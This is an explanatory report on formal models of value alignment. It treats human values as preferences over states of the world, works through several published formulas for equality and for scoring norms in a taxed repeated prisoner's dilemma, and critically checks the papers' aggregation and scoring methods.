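# Human values as preferences over future states of the world, and how to aggregate them across agents and values

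## States of the world, values and preference orderings

Researchers who study artificial agents often model a human value, such as equality, security or privacy, as a preference between states of the world. A person who values equality between men and women prefers a world in which both earn the same to one in which women earn less, and the strength of that preference can vary. *Value alignment* (Sierra, Osman and colleagues, 2021) presents a small formal model of this idea. The model dates from at least 2019, since Szabo, Such and Criado (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Values and Norms in Practical Reasoning*, cite it as a paper from a workshop on responsible AI agents that year. Combining such preferences across people is a much older problem. It belongs to social choice theory, the branch of economics that studies rules for turning many people's preferences into one collective choice.

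A system that chooses between futures on behalf of people who disagree needs a definition of what each person prefers, and then a rule for combining those preferences. Suppose a city hands its traffic control to software, which can send the morning traffic through the centre to save time or round by the motorway to save fuel. The residents weigh speed and sustainability differently, but the software still has to choose a route. Better information may not end the disagreement. Atkinson and Bench-Capon quote the legal philosopher Chaïm Perelman, who held that people who oppose each other over a decision need not have made "some error of logic or calculation"; they may differ about which rule applies, which ends count or what a value means.

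### The world as states and transitions

A state is a complete description of the world, or of its relevant part, at one moment. An action takes the world from one state to another, and each such step is a transition. Sierra and colleagues model these as a labelled transition system, a standard object in computer science, written $(S, A, T)$. Here $S$ is the set of states, $A$ is the set of actions, and $T$ is a set of triples $(s, a, s')$, each of which is a transition labelled with the action $a$ that can lead from state $s$ to state $s'$.

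In their example, a worker has $x$ euros in state $s$. The action "salary received" leads to $s'$, in which she has $x$ plus her salary. With a 20% income tax, the same action leads instead to $s''$, in which she has $x$ plus 0.8 times her salary. If she starts with 1,000 euros and her salary is 2,000, she ends up with 3,000 euros without the tax and 2,600 with it. The tax is a norm, a rule that changes which actions are available or what they lead to, so comparing two tax laws means comparing two transition systems.

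Whoever describes the states decides which values can affect preferences between them. The payday example records only one worker's money. Someone who values equality has no reason to prefer either $s'$ or $s''$, because the model has no second person to compare the worker with, and it leaves out anything the 400 euros of tax might pay for, such as a school. Sierra and colleagues therefore tie each value to a set of relevant properties. For equality between men and women, the set includes equal pay and equal parental leave, but not whether engineers earn between 40,000 and 50,000 euros.

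A path is a sequence of transitions, each beginning in the state where the last one ended, and it represents one possible future. A labelled transition system lists what can happen but not how likely it is. Later models often add probabilities. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) uses one in which breaking a rule can lead to one state if someone detects and punishes it and to another if nobody does. A companion paper, *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026), applies preferences directly to whole paths, which are called trajectories in that paper.

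### Orders, numbers and aggregation

Take a firm with two employees, a woman and a man, and three states it might be in.

| State | Woman earns | Man earns | Total pay | Pay gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 0 |
| B | 1,900 | 2,300 | 4,200 | 400 |
| C | 1,500 | 1,500 | 3,000 | 0 |

A *weak order* is a ranking that compares every pair of states, allows ties and is transitive (if X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z). A and C tie on equality of pay, and both rank above B. B ranks first on prosperity, measured as total pay, followed by A and then C.

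A *partial order* is also transitive, but it may leave some pairs unranked. Suppose one state ranks above another only if it is at least as good on both values and better on one. Then A ranks above C because it is just as equal and richer, but A and B are unranked. This is different from a tie. If both employees in A got another 10 euros, a tie would break in A's favour, but the unranked pair would stay unranked because B would still pay more in total and less equally. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, represent a value by a weak order, even though they grant that human preferences may be incomplete where values are incommensurable, meaning that they have no common scale. They want software agents to be coherent at least locally, so the weak order is better read as a requirement on the software than as a finding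 about people.

A *utility function* gives each state a number, with higher numbers for higher-ranked states. For equality, we can use minus the pay gap, which gives 0 for A, −400 for B and 0 for C. The numbers 7, 1 and 7 would also work, because they rank the states in the same order. The information is *ordinal* if only the order of the numbers carries meaning, as when we say that B has more total pay than A, and A more than C. If the sizes of the differences also carry meaning, the information is *cardinal*, and we can say that the drop in total pay from A to C (1,000 euros) is five times the drop from B to A (200 euros).

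An *aggregation function* turns several preferences into one. Total pay minus the pay gap ranks A first with 4,000, ahead of B with 3,800 and C with 3,000. If the gap counts for a quarter as much, B comes first with 4,100, and if it counts for half as much, A and B tie. The choice of scores matters too. Suppose that, instead of subtracting the gap, we add equality scores of 7 for A, 1 for B and 7 for C at full weight. These scores rank the three states by equality in the same order as the gap does, but B now beats A by 4,201 to 4,007. Two utility functions can therefore describe one value equally well and still lead to different choices when they are added to the scores for another value.

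### Ranking values and ranking states

People rank values by importance, for example by putting security above pleasure. They also rank states of the world by a single value, for example by putting state A above state B on equality. Both kinds of ranking are called "preferences", and they are easy to confuse.

Sierra and colleagues draw on the theory of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who measures how important values are to people. *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations* (Schwartz, 2023) distinguishes ten basic values, among them security, power, tradition and universalism (which includes equality and social justice). Schwartz's longer questionnaire asks people to rate 56 items as guiding principles in their lives. The answers give an order of importance, but they do not show which of two tax laws a respondent would prefer, or what the respondent takes "equality" to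 require of a tax law. Sierra and colleagues make the same distinction between their model and earlier work on choosing norms for a society. The earlier work ranks values against one another and takes as given how well each norm supports each value, while Sierra and colleagues use a ranking of states to define a single value.

Schwartz reports a survey result that shows how much people's preferences over states of the world can differ from their values. A widely used questionnaire classed people as "materialist" or "post-materialist" by the goals they chose for their country, one of which was fighting rising prices. When Clarke and colleagues replaced that item with "creating more jobs", the number of materialists changed substantially. The jobs item produced more materialists when unemployment was high, and the prices item produced more when inflation was high. Respondents' deeper priorities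 presumably did not depend on which version they received, but what they wanted next depended on the state their country was in.

Ranking values by importance does not settle the ranking of states either. In an example from Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues' 2026 work on single agents, a driver chooses between a city route, $e_1$, and a motorway, $e_2$. The scores are costs written as negative numbers, so a score closer to zero is better. Route $e_1$ scores −1.8 on efficiency and −2.0 on sustainability; $e_2$ scores −2.1 and −1.2. The driver counts efficiency double, which gives $2(-1.8) - 2.0 = -5.6$ for $e_1$ and $2(-2.1) - 1.2 = -5.4$ for $e_2$. The driver therefore prefers $e_2$, the more sustainable route, even though efficiency is the more important value and $e_1$ is more efficient. (One sentence in the paper reverses the efficiency comparison, but the numbers and the formula beside it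 are right.) Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues add that the result depends on units. If time is measured in units half as long, the efficiency scores double and $e_1$ wins by −9.2 to −9.6 with the same weights, so "twice as important" has no definite meaning until the scales are fixed.

An agent's value system consists of its values, its interpretation of each, and the importance it gives to each. The agent needs all three because a single act usually affects several values. Schwartz's example is going to church, which may express tradition, conformity, security and benevolence at the expense of hedonism, self-direction and stimulation. Schwartz (2022) writes in *Understanding values* that people manage such conflicts by pursuing competing values through different acts at different times. Software that has to choose one route for a single trip cannot spread competing values across several acts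 in this way.

### What the model assumes

Sierra and colleagues take from Schwartz a cognitive view of values, in which values are standards in an agent's mind that refer to desirable goals and apply across situations. Since values belong to agents, every preference in the model is labelled with both an agent and a value, and two agents may both hold a value called "equality" but rank states differently by it. Since values apply across situations, an agent must be able to compare any two states, even ones it has never encountered, which is a demanding requirement. Schwartz's insistence on goals suits a model that ranks states. Another psychologist, Milton Rokeach, had also counted modes of conduct as values, but Schwartz found neither conceptual nor empirical support for doing so. Yet Schwartz's own items include "honest" and "obedient", which are hard to turn into properties of a state.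 He also describes values as infused with feeling, which the mathematics leaves out, and as ordered by importance, which is not part of the definition of a single preference and has to be added through the aggregation function.

The model is also consequentialist, meaning that it rates an action by the state it leads to. Two actions with the same result therefore get the same rating, even if one of them involved breaking a promise. In a footnote, Sierra and colleagues concede that consequentialism "eventually commits to commensurable values", though not to any one way of combining them. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues find that consequentialism is by far the most common position in work on value-aware agents. They mention, as an exception, a method that learns duties from people's judgements about actions.

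Sierra and colleagues treat norms as a social means of promoting desired behaviour and discouraging other behaviour, through incentives that change the outcomes of actions. On this view, a norm has merit only through the transitions it produces. For example, a tax serves equality if it moves the world to states that rank higher by equality. The calculation does not include the authority of the parliament that passed the tax, and it includes a right that the tax protects or infringes only if that right is part of the description of the states.

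The intended setting is a regulated online system in which all agents share a single state of the world at any moment. Agents can therefore disagree about how good a state is but not about which state they are in. Many real policy disputes, however, are about what the current state of the world is.

### Earlier models

The idea that actions promote or demote values entered computer science largely through the study of argument. *Persuasion in Practical Argument* (Bench-Capon, 2003) starts from the courtroom, where a judge should have a rational ground for favouring one side's argument. One way to find such a ground is to relate each argument to the purposes of the law, or to the value that a decision for that side would promote. Argumentation systems of this type assumed a function that fixes which values a state or action promotes. In *Practical Reasoning Using Values*, van der Weide et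 al. (2009) objected that this takes for granted what people argue about, since values are abstract and open to many interpretations. They instead defined values as preferences and supplied patterns of argument for reasoning about them. In *States, goals and values*, Atkinson and Bench-Capon (2016) used transition systems much like the one above, in which each transition is labelled with every value it promotes or demotes, and added a way to record where agents differ over what counts as fulfilling a goal.

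A separate line of work gives an agent a desired level of satisfaction for each value and has it choose the plan that best moves the current levels towards the desired ones. Sierra and colleagues set motivation aside. They keep the idea of a value as a preference between states and quantify that preference with a number from −1 to 1, written Prf. This lets them average preferences and use the averages to score a norm.

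### Four quantities

Suppose a town is considering putting cameras in its park. State $s$ is the park without cameras, and $s'$ is the park with them. Two residents, Anna and Ben, each score the change from $s$ to $s'$ on two values, security and privacy. A positive score means the cameras are an improvement. The scores are invented, and every combined score is a plain average.

| | Security | Privacy | Both values |
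|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| Ben | 0.2 | −0.8 | −0.3 |
| Anna and Ben | 0.4 | −0.5 | −0.05 |

The table contains the four quantities that Sierra and colleagues define:

- **One agent, one value**, $\mathrm{Prf}^{\alpha}_{v}(s,s')$: how much agent $\alpha$, judging by value $v$, prefers $s'$ to $s$. Anna's 0.6 for security is an example. These numbers are the raw material.
- **One agent, many values**, $\mathrm{Prf}^{\alpha}_{V}(s,s')$: the right-hand column. All things considered, Anna is for the cameras and Ben is against them.
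- **Many agents, one value**, $\mathrm{Prf}^{G}_{v}(s,s')$: the bottom row. As a group $G$, the two find the park with cameras safer and less private.
- **Many agents, many values**, $\mathrm{Prf}^{G}_{V}(s,s')$: the bottom right-hand corner, −0.05, which is a very narrow vote against the cameras.

Sierra and colleagues leave the choice of aggregation functions to future work and offer the arithmetic average as a simple, well-behaved option. *Measuring Value Alignment* (2023) uses the same averages but reverses the sign convention, so a positive number means that the first state is better.

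Even the plain average depends on earlier decisions. The right-hand column changes with who drew up the list of values and how finely they divided it. Schwartz's theory has a classic version with 10 values and a refined one with 19, as *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test* explains, and a concern listed as two values instead of one counts twice. In the bottom row, the problem is that Anna and Ben may not mean the same thing by "privacy". Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that a society nearly agrees on what its values mean and disagrees mainly about their importance. They think this assumption is reasonable in medicine, where terms such as autonomy have a settled use, but concede that it can fail elsewhere. For example, some people take fairness to mean balanced give and take, and others an equal share of the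 work. Where the assumption fails, the 0.4 and the −0.5 in the bottom row are averages of scores that measure different things.

Averaging either the right-hand column or the bottom row gives the corner figure, −0.05. Sierra and colleagues point out that the two results match because both steps use averages. If Anna and Ben each combine their own values by a different method, the group's preference can depend on whether values or people are combined first.

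## Measuring how strongly a value favours one state over another

Anna's 0.6 for security was invented, but a system that acts on such numbers has to get them from the states themselves. Sierra and colleagues define $\mathrm{Prf}^{\alpha}_{v}(s,s')$ as a function that ranges from −1 to 1. It is positive if the agent prefers $s'$, negative if it prefers $s$, and 0 if it likes both equally. The function is defined for every pair of states, including pairs that no action connects and pairs in which $s$ and $s'$ are the same.

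The worked example in *Measuring Value Alignment* also follows this reading, although the paper states the opposite sign convention elsewhere. A self-driving car's move from a safe state to an unsafe one scores −0.2 on safety, and its move from the unsafe state to an accident scores −0.4.

### From state properties to a degree

The degree depends on the properties relevant to the value. If $\Phi_v$ is the set of those properties, Sierra and colleagues write

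$$\mathrm{Prf}_v(s,s') = f\big(P(s \models \Phi_v),\, P(s' \models \Phi_v)\big),$$

where $s \models \Phi_v$ means that state $s$ satisfies the properties.

The paper calls $P$ a probability but explains it as a degree of satisfaction, which is a different thing. In the firm where the woman earns 1,900 euros and the man 2,300, both salaries are known, so the probability that they are equal is 0, and it would still be 0 if she earned 500. A degree of satisfaction could instead be her salary divided by his, which is 0.83 in the first case and 0.22 in the second. Only a degree of satisfaction can show that the gap has narrowed, and the formulas in the paper's example give degrees of satisfaction.

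Even when everyone agrees on $P$, the degree depends on the choice of $f$. Suppose satisfaction rises from 0.5 to 0.8. If $f$ is the difference, the degree is 0.3. If $f$ is the difference as a share of the larger figure, the degree is 0.375. If $f$ records only the direction of change, the degree is 1. In 2021, Sierra and colleagues left both $P$ and $f$ to future work. *Measuring Value Alignment* gives each value its own $f$ but does not specify any of these functions.

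### One move, five formulas

Sierra and colleagues give concrete formulas for one example, a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two agents choose whether to cooperate or defect. They get 6 each if both cooperate and 3 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 9 and the other gets nothing. A state is a pair $(x, y)$, the wealth that the first and second agent have accumulated. Formulas 7 to 10 express four things an agent might mean by "equality". *Value-Alignment Equilibrium in Multiagent Systems* (Montes and Sierra, 2021) replaces these four with a formula based on the Gini index, a standard measure of economic inequality.

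The four older formulas use two ingredients. One is the inequality of a state, which is the gap in wealth as a share of the richer agent's wealth. The other is an agent's relative gain, which is the change in its wealth as a share of the larger of the two amounts:

$$I(s) = \frac{|x-y|}{\max\{x,y\}}, \qquad g_x = \frac{x'-x}{\max\{x,x'\}}, \qquad g_y = \frac{y'-y}{\max\{y,y'\}}.$$

For two agents the Gini index is $GI(s) = |x-y|/(2(x+y))$, which runs from 0 to ½.

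Suppose wealth changes from (10, 10) to (20, 10), with the first agent as the judge. Inequality rises from 0 to 0.5, the first agent's relative gain is 0.5, and the second agent's is 0. The degrees in the table and the other checks of these formulas below were calculated for this report and are not figures from the papers.

| Formula | Definition | What the agent is supposed to prefer | Degree | Degree for the reverse move |
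|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equation 7 | $I(s) - I(s')$ | More equal states | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Equation 8 | $(1 - I(s'))\,g_x$ | More equal states, but only if its own gain is not lower | +0.25 | −0.5 |
| Equation 9 | $(g_x - g_y)/2$ | States with more gain for itself, but only if equality is not lower | +0.25 | −0.25 |
| Equation 10 | $g_x$ | States with more gain for itself, regardless of equality | +0.5 | −0.5 |
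| Gini formula | $1 - 4\,GI(s')$ | States with high equality | +0.33 | +1 |

Equality fell, but only equation 7 gives a negative degree. It compares only the inequality of the two states, so its sign is what most people would expect from a value called equality. Its one technical flaw is that it divides by zero at (0, 0), the state before the first round, so a program needs a convention for that state.

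Equation 8 multiplies the agent's relative gain by the equality of the new state. The second factor is never negative, so a rise in inequality can reduce the positive degree an agent gets from becoming richer but cannot make it negative. For the move from (10, 10) to (20, 10), this factor halves the degree from 0.5 to 0.25. In the verbal description, however, the agent prefers more equal states provided it does not lose by them. Since (20, 10) is less equal than (10, 10), that description does not support a positive degree.

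Equation 10 is positive because the first agent's wealth doubled. It leaves out the other agent's wealth, which makes it an odd interpretation of equality. Sierra and colleagues explain that people differ both in what they mean by equality and in how much they value it. The four formulas mix these two differences. An agent that uses equation 10 is better described as not caring about equality than as having an unusual idea of it.

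### What equation 9 ranks

Equation 9 looks like a compromise between self-interest and fairness, since it subtracts the other agent's relative gain from the agent's own. To see what it does, write the relative gain in terms of the ratio $r = x'/x$. If wealth rises, $g_x = 1 - 1/r$, and if it falls, $g_x = r - 1$. Both expressions increase with $r$, and they meet at $r = 1$, so a higher ratio always means a higher relative gain. The same function turns $y'/y$ into $g_y$. Equation 9 is therefore positive exactly when

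$$\frac{x'}{x} > \frac{y'}{y}, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad \frac{x'}{y'} > \frac{x}{y}.$$

In effect, the agent ranks states by the ratio of its wealth to the other agent's. While it is the poorer of the two, a rise in this ratio increases equality until it catches up. Once it is level or ahead, a rise increases inequality, but the degree is still positive. The move to (20, 10) therefore scores +0.25, even though the verbal description rules out preferring a less equal state.

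The description also fails in the other direction. If both agents go from 10 to 20, the first agent should prefer the new state because it is richer and equality is unchanged, but equation 9 gives 0. A move from (20, 10) to (10, 1) halves the first agent's wealth and raises inequality from 0.5 to 0.9, yet the degree is $(-0.5 + 0.9)/2 = +0.2$, because the other agent loses a larger share of its wealth. This move does not occur in the game, where wealth never falls, but the definition of Prf requires a degree for every pair of states.

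### Grading the new state alone

The Gini formula gives +0.33 because it depends only on the new state. The Gini index of (20, 10) is 1/6, so the degree is $1 - 4/6 = 1/3$. The degree is positive whenever the richer agent in the new state has less than three times the wealth of the poorer one. It can also be negative when equality improves, as in a move from (100, 10) to (40, 10), which scores −0.2.

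Montes and Sierra note that their formula depends only on the state after the move and that other formulas could track changes in the index instead. Because the game starts from perfect equality, they found it more helpful to monitor the disparity that builds up than to compare consecutive states. That is sensible, but the result does not fit the definition of a preference between two states. Staying at (10, 10) scores +1, although the definition, which Montes and Sierra restate, requires 0 when the agent likes both states equally. Nearly the same thing happens in the game whenever both agents defect when their wealth is equal. For example, wealth goes from (10, 10) to (13, 13) and equality does not change, but the degree is +1.

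Their formula for personal gain has a similar feature. It ranks the four possible payoffs and spaces them evenly, so that a gain of 0 scores −1, 3 scores −1/3, 6 scores +1/3 and 9 scores +1. An agent that gains 3 is richer than before, but the degree is negative because the formula compares the payoff with the round's other possible payoffs. Prf is supposed to compare the new state with the old one.

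In *Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems*, Montes and Sierra (2022) grade single states explicitly, using a function $f_v$ for each value that maps states to numbers between −1 (strongly opposes the value) and +1 (strongly promotes it). For equality they use $1 - 2\,GI(s)$, which gives 1 for (10, 10) and 0.67 for (20, 10). Moving from the first state to the second changes the grade by −0.33, which is the same size as the degree from the 2021 formula but has the opposite sign.

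### When degrees form a coherent ordering

Numbers assigned to pairs of states need not fit together. Three conditions are useful here, each stated for all states $s$, $s'$ and $s''$:

- **Antisymmetry:** $\mathrm{Prf}(s',s) = -\mathrm{Prf}(s,s')$. Reversing a move reverses the sign of its degree. It follows that staying put scores 0.
- **Transitivity:** if $\mathrm{Prf}(s,s') \ge 0$ and $\mathrm{Prf}(s',s'') \ge 0$, then $\mathrm{Prf}(s,s'') \ge 0$.
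- **Additivity:** $\mathrm{Prf}(s,s'') = \mathrm{Prf}(s,s') + \mathrm{Prf}(s',s'')$. In the car example, going straight from safe to an accident would have to score −0.6.

Antisymmetry and transitivity together guarantee a weak order of the states. Every pair has a degree, its sign says which state ranks higher, and the rankings do not run in circles. Additivity is stronger and implies both of the others. It is also exactly the condition under which the degrees come from a utility function $u$, so that

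$$\mathrm{Prf}(s,s') = u(s') - u(s).$$

One direction is immediate, since $u(s') - u(s)$ plus $u(s'') - u(s')$ equals $u(s'') - u(s)$. For the other direction, fix any state $s_0$ as a reference point and define $u(s)$ as $\mathrm{Prf}(s_0,s)$. Additivity gives $\mathrm{Prf}(s_0,s') = \mathrm{Prf}(s_0,s) + \mathrm{Prf}(s,s')$, which rearranges to the formula above. A different reference point only adds a constant to $u$. The additivity condition is called Sincov's equation, after Dmitrii Sincov, who solved it in 1903. Gronau (2014), in *Translation Equation and Sincov's Equation*, points out that the logician Gottlob Frege had published the solution in 1874.

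Of the five formulas, only equation 7 is additive, with $u(s) = -I(s)$. Equation 8 is not even antisymmetric. The move to (20, 10) scores +0.25 and the move back scores −0.5, so a round trip that changes nothing totals −0.25. A psychologist might accept that, since people can mind a loss more than they enjoy an equal gain, but no single utility function can reproduce these scores. The Gini formula does worse, scoring +0.33 one way and +1 the other, so each state counts as better than the other.

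Equations 9 and 10 rank states coherently, but the scores for successive moves do not add up to the score for the whole move. By equation 10, going from 10 to 20 scores 0.5, and so does going from 20 to 40, but going from 10 to 40 scores 0.75. Any formula that gives every doubling 0.5 must fail in this way, because three doublings in a row would need a score of 1.5, and scores are limited to between −1 and 1. If scores are additive, the utilities of the best and worst states can differ by at most 1, so a move that scores exactly 1 must go from the worst possible state to the best.

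Additivity matters most when a system sums degrees along a path, because without it the total can depend on the route as well as the endpoints. The simplest way to guarantee additivity is to grade each state and take the differences between grades. If grades run from −1 to 1, the differences run from −2 to 2, so they have to be halved to fit the range of Prf. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues also start with a function that scores single items and derive the preferences between pairs from it. They learn such functions from data.

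### Repairing degrees that do not add up

If people supply the degrees of preference directly, the degrees may not be additive, so this should be tested. *categorial preferences and utility functions*, a post on the forum LessWrong, considers someone who slightly prefers cats to dogs and strongly prefers dogs to snakes. If those strengths are 1 and 2, additivity requires the preference for cats over snakes to be 3. The post shows that a set of such comparisons can come from a utility function if and only if the strengths around every closed loop sum to zero, where reversing a comparison changes its sign. Incomplete comparisons can also pass this test, but if they fall into groups with no comparisons between them, someone still has to decide how utilities in one group compare with those in another.

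Real answers will often fail the test. In *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008) use least squares to find the scores whose differences come closest to the stated degrees of preference, and treat the remaining error as a measure of how far to trust the result. They note that even one person can make inconsistent comparisons by judging on several criteria at once.

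We can try this on equation 9, which gives 0.25 for the move from (10, 10) to (20, 10), and 0 for the move from there to (200, 100), because the first agent is still twice as rich as the second. For these degrees to add up, the direct move from (10, 10) to (200, 100) would also have to score 0.25, but it scores only 0.025 because both relative gains are close to 1 and nearly cancel. The best-fitting utilities for (10, 10), (20, 10) and (200, 100) are about −0.09, 0.08 and 0.01. The differences between these utilities are each off by 0.075 from the degrees equation 9 gives. The utilities also rank (200, 100) below (20, 10), although equation 9 treats the two as equal. Fitting utilities in this way can therefore change the ranking of states as well as the strengths of preference.

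### Whether strengths of preference should add up

Some economists think additivity is too demanding an assumption about people's preferences. Gerasimou (2019), in *Simple Preference Intensity Comparisons*, describes a parent who prefers school A to school B more strongly than school C to school D. The parent can sincerely say so without being able to say that the first preference is 1.7 times as strong as the second. Cardinal utility, in which ratios of utility differences are meaningful, implies that such a figure exists. Gerasimou compares this precision to that of a professional thermometer.

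Gerasimou keeps antisymmetry and replaces additivity with a weaker condition, lateral consistency. If the parent prefers A to B and B to C, the preference for A over C must be at least as strong as each of the other two, but need not equal their sum. This ensures transitivity. Equation 10 satisfies the condition, since 0.75 is more than 0.5. Equation 9 violates it, because its degree for the direct move, 0.025, is smaller than the 0.25 for the first step.

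The weaker condition allows patterns that no utility function can represent. Suppose the parent ranks the schools A, B, C, D from best to worst and prefers A to B more strongly than C to D, but also prefers B to D more strongly than A to C. If strengths were differences in utility, the first comparison would mean $u(A) - u(B) > u(C) - u(D)$. Adding $u(B) - u(C)$ to both sides gives $u(A) - u(C) > u(B) - u(D)$, which contradicts the second comparison. Gerasimou regards such patterns as perfectly reasonable. The parent is hard to call irrational, since the ranking of the schools is consistent.

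Strengths are also hard to measure in practice. One common method uses gambles. A comment on the LessWrong post gives the example of someone who is indifferent between ice cream for certain and a gamble with an 80% chance of chocolate cake and a 20% chance of going hungry. If going hungry counts as zero, the cake is worth 1.25 times as much as the ice cream. As Gerasimou notes, economists have long objected that such choices also reflect how a person feels about risk.

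Suppes and Winet (1955), in *An Axiomatization of Utility Based on the Notion of Utility Differences*, use exchanges of household appliances instead of gambles. A housewife who would rather have a waffle iron and a waxer than a toaster and a blender shows that the step from toaster to waffle iron is worth more to her than the step from waxer to blender. Enough such exchanges would rank all the differences. The method assumes that an appliance's worth to her does not depend on which others she owns. It is also hard to apply to states of the world, because a state is a complete description and nobody can have two at once.

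Without additivity, the sign of the averages that Sierra and colleagues propose can depend on an arbitrary choice of scale. In Gerasimou's model only the order of the strengths is meaningful, so squaring every degree while keeping its sign loses no information. Suppose a change scores 0.6 on one value, −0.4 on a second and −0.3 on a third. The sum is −0.1, so the average counts against the change. After squaring, the scores are 0.36, −0.16 and −0.09, which sum to +0.11, so the average favours the change. An average of degrees therefore needs cardinal information that people may not be able to give.

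## Scoring whole futures rather than single steps

A preference degree compares two states, but a norm such as a tax changes many transitions at once, and its effects build up over time. Sierra and colleagues score a norm by averaging the preference degrees over all the futures it allows. The calculation has four steps:

1. Apply the norm $n$ to the world. Some actions may now lead to different states, which gives a new transition system.
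2. List every path in the new system.
3. For every transition on every path, find how much agent $\alpha$, judging by value $v$, prefers the later state to the earlier one.
4. Add up these degrees and divide by the number of transitions.

In symbols,

$$\mathrm{Algn}^{\alpha}_{n,v} = \frac{\sum_{p}\sum_{d=1}^{\mathrm{length}(p)} \mathrm{Prf}^{\alpha}_{v}(p_I[d],\,p_F[d])}{\sum_{p}\mathrm{length}(p)},$$

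where $p_I[d]$ and $p_F[d]$ are the states before and after the $d$-th transition of path $p$. A positive alignment score means that, on average, a step under the norm leads to a state the agent prefers. The degrees belong to one agent, so the score does too, and two people can score the same tax differently.

The list of paths soon becomes too long to write out. If two players each choose between two actions, each round has four possible outcomes, and ten rounds allow $4^{10}$ paths, just over a million. Sierra and colleagues therefore draw a random sample of $x$ paths of length $l$ and divide the sum of their degrees by $x \times l$.

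The relative alignment of two norms is the difference between their scores. This difference often matters more than the sign of either score, because even the best available norm can have a negative score.

### Taxing the prisoner's dilemma

Sierra and colleagues test the method on the repeated prisoner's dilemma with three norms. One imposes no tax. An incremental tax takes nothing from a gain of 0 or 3, takes 3 from a gain of 6, and takes 5 from a gain of 9. A flat tax takes a third of every gain. Neither player receives the tax money.

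Suppose one agent always cooperates and the other defects in 5 of 10 rounds. The table gives the cooperator's amount first.

| | No tax | Incremental tax | One-third tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 6, 6 | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
| Only the other agent defects | 0, 9 | 0, 4 | 0, 6 |
| Both defect | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 2, 2 |
| Wealth after 10 rounds | 30, 75 | 15, 35 | 20, 50 |
| Final inequality | 0.600 | 0.571 | 0.600 |
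| Alignment score | −0.060 | −0.057 | −0.060 |

The scores use equation 7, under which the degree of a move is the inequality before it minus the inequality after it. The sum of these degrees along a path telescopes. Every state between the first and the last appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so only the two ends remain:

$$\sum_{d=1}^{l}\big[I(s_{d-1}) - I(s_d)\big] = I(s_0) - I(s_l).$$

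Equation 7 is undefined at the starting state, (0, 0), but the natural convention is to treat that state as perfectly equal. The score is then the final inequality divided by −10.

Inequality cannot exceed 1, so the worst possible score over ten rounds is −0.1, and a score of −0.060 is 60% of that. Over 100 rounds, the same final inequality would give −0.006, so scores are comparable only between paths of the same length.

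Sierra and colleagues obtained the same ranking from 20,000 sampled paths, with the incremental tax first and the other two tied. The ranking holds for any number of defections from 1 to 9, not just 5. If the other agent defects $k$ times in ten rounds, final inequality is $3k/(20+k)$ without tax and $4k/(30+k)$ with the incremental tax. The two are equal when $k$ is 0 or 10, and the second is lower for every $k$ in between. The flat tax does not change inequality because it multiplies both agents' wealth by two thirds, and the measure depends only on the ratio between them.

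The equality score does not account for the wealth lost under the incremental tax. In the table, the tax cuts the agents' combined wealth from 105 to 50 and lowers inequality from 0.600 to 0.571. The agents also choose their actions without considering the tax, even though norms are treated as incentives in the model. Under the incremental tax, mutual cooperation pays each agent 3, the same as mutual defection, so agents lose the reason they had to cooperate in the original game. If agents responded to incentives, they might all defect, and inequality would then be zero under any of the three norms.

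Some of the published results do not follow from the formulas. When both agents choose at random, Sierra and colleagues report a three-way tie and explain that random play leads to an egalitarian society. But in any one game, one agent usually finishes ahead, even though the two have equal wealth on average. A direct calculation gives an expected final inequality of about 0.28 without tax and 0.23 with the incremental tax. This difference is larger than the one that produces the clear ranking in the table above, and far too large to be sampling error with 20,000 paths.

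Another discrepancy involves equation 10, which measures only the agent's own relative gain. An agent who always cooperates gets 0 or 6 in each round without tax, 0 or 3 with the incremental tax, and 0 or 4 with the flat tax. The relative gains are the same in all three cases, so the norms should tie, but Sierra and colleagues rank no tax first, the flat tax second and the incremental tax last. Giving the agents a little starting wealth to avoid dividing by zero would produce this order, so the ranking may have resulted from the convention used for (0, 0).

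### Choices hidden in the average

The average gives every path and every transition the same weight. Sierra and colleagues acknowledge that real transitions are not equally likely and suggest giving improbable ones less weight when the probabilities are known. *Measuring Value Alignment* describes the world as a Markov decision process, a model in which an action can lead to several states, each with its own probability, but its formula still assumes that each action has one definite result and that all paths are equally likely.

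The paper's self-driving car shows how much this matters. Driving fast takes the car from safe to unsafe with probability 0.8, and from unsafe to an accident with probability 0.6. As before, these changes score −0.2 and −0.4 on safety. Suppose that the car otherwise stays in the state it is in, and that it starts safe and drives fast twice. Four paths are possible:

| Path | Average degree | Probability |
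|---|---|---|
| Safe, safe, safe | 0 | 0.04 |
| Safe, safe, unsafe | −0.1 | 0.16 |
| Safe, unsafe, unsafe | −0.1 | 0.32 |
| Safe, unsafe, accident | −0.3 | 0.48 |

The score is −0.125 when the paths are weighted equally and falls to −0.192 when they are weighted by probability, because the worst path is also the most likely. The paper reports about −0.22, from four paths that it does not list. It also scores the rule "always drive slow" at 0 because the car stays safe, but in its table the probability that a slow car stays safe is only 0.9.

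The two papers also average differently. Sierra and colleagues pool all transitions, so a long path counts for more than a short one. *Measuring Value Alignment* averages within each path and then across paths. If one path has a single transition that scores −0.4 and another has four transitions that score 0.1 each, pooling gives 0, while averaging path by path gives −0.15. The two methods give the same result if all paths have the same length, as they do in the sampled version.

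The timing of changes has no effect on the score either. Suppose inequality rises from 0 to 0.5 and then falls back to 0. By equation 7, the two steps score −0.5 and +0.5, which cancel. Many models of sequential decisions discount later steps, and a discount of 10% per step would make the total −0.5 + 0.45 = −0.05. Sierra and colleagues mention giving more weight to the distant future instead, because it might be more important. With either adjustment, the total no longer depends only on the first and last states, and agents who discount at different rates will disagree about a path even if they agree about every state on it.

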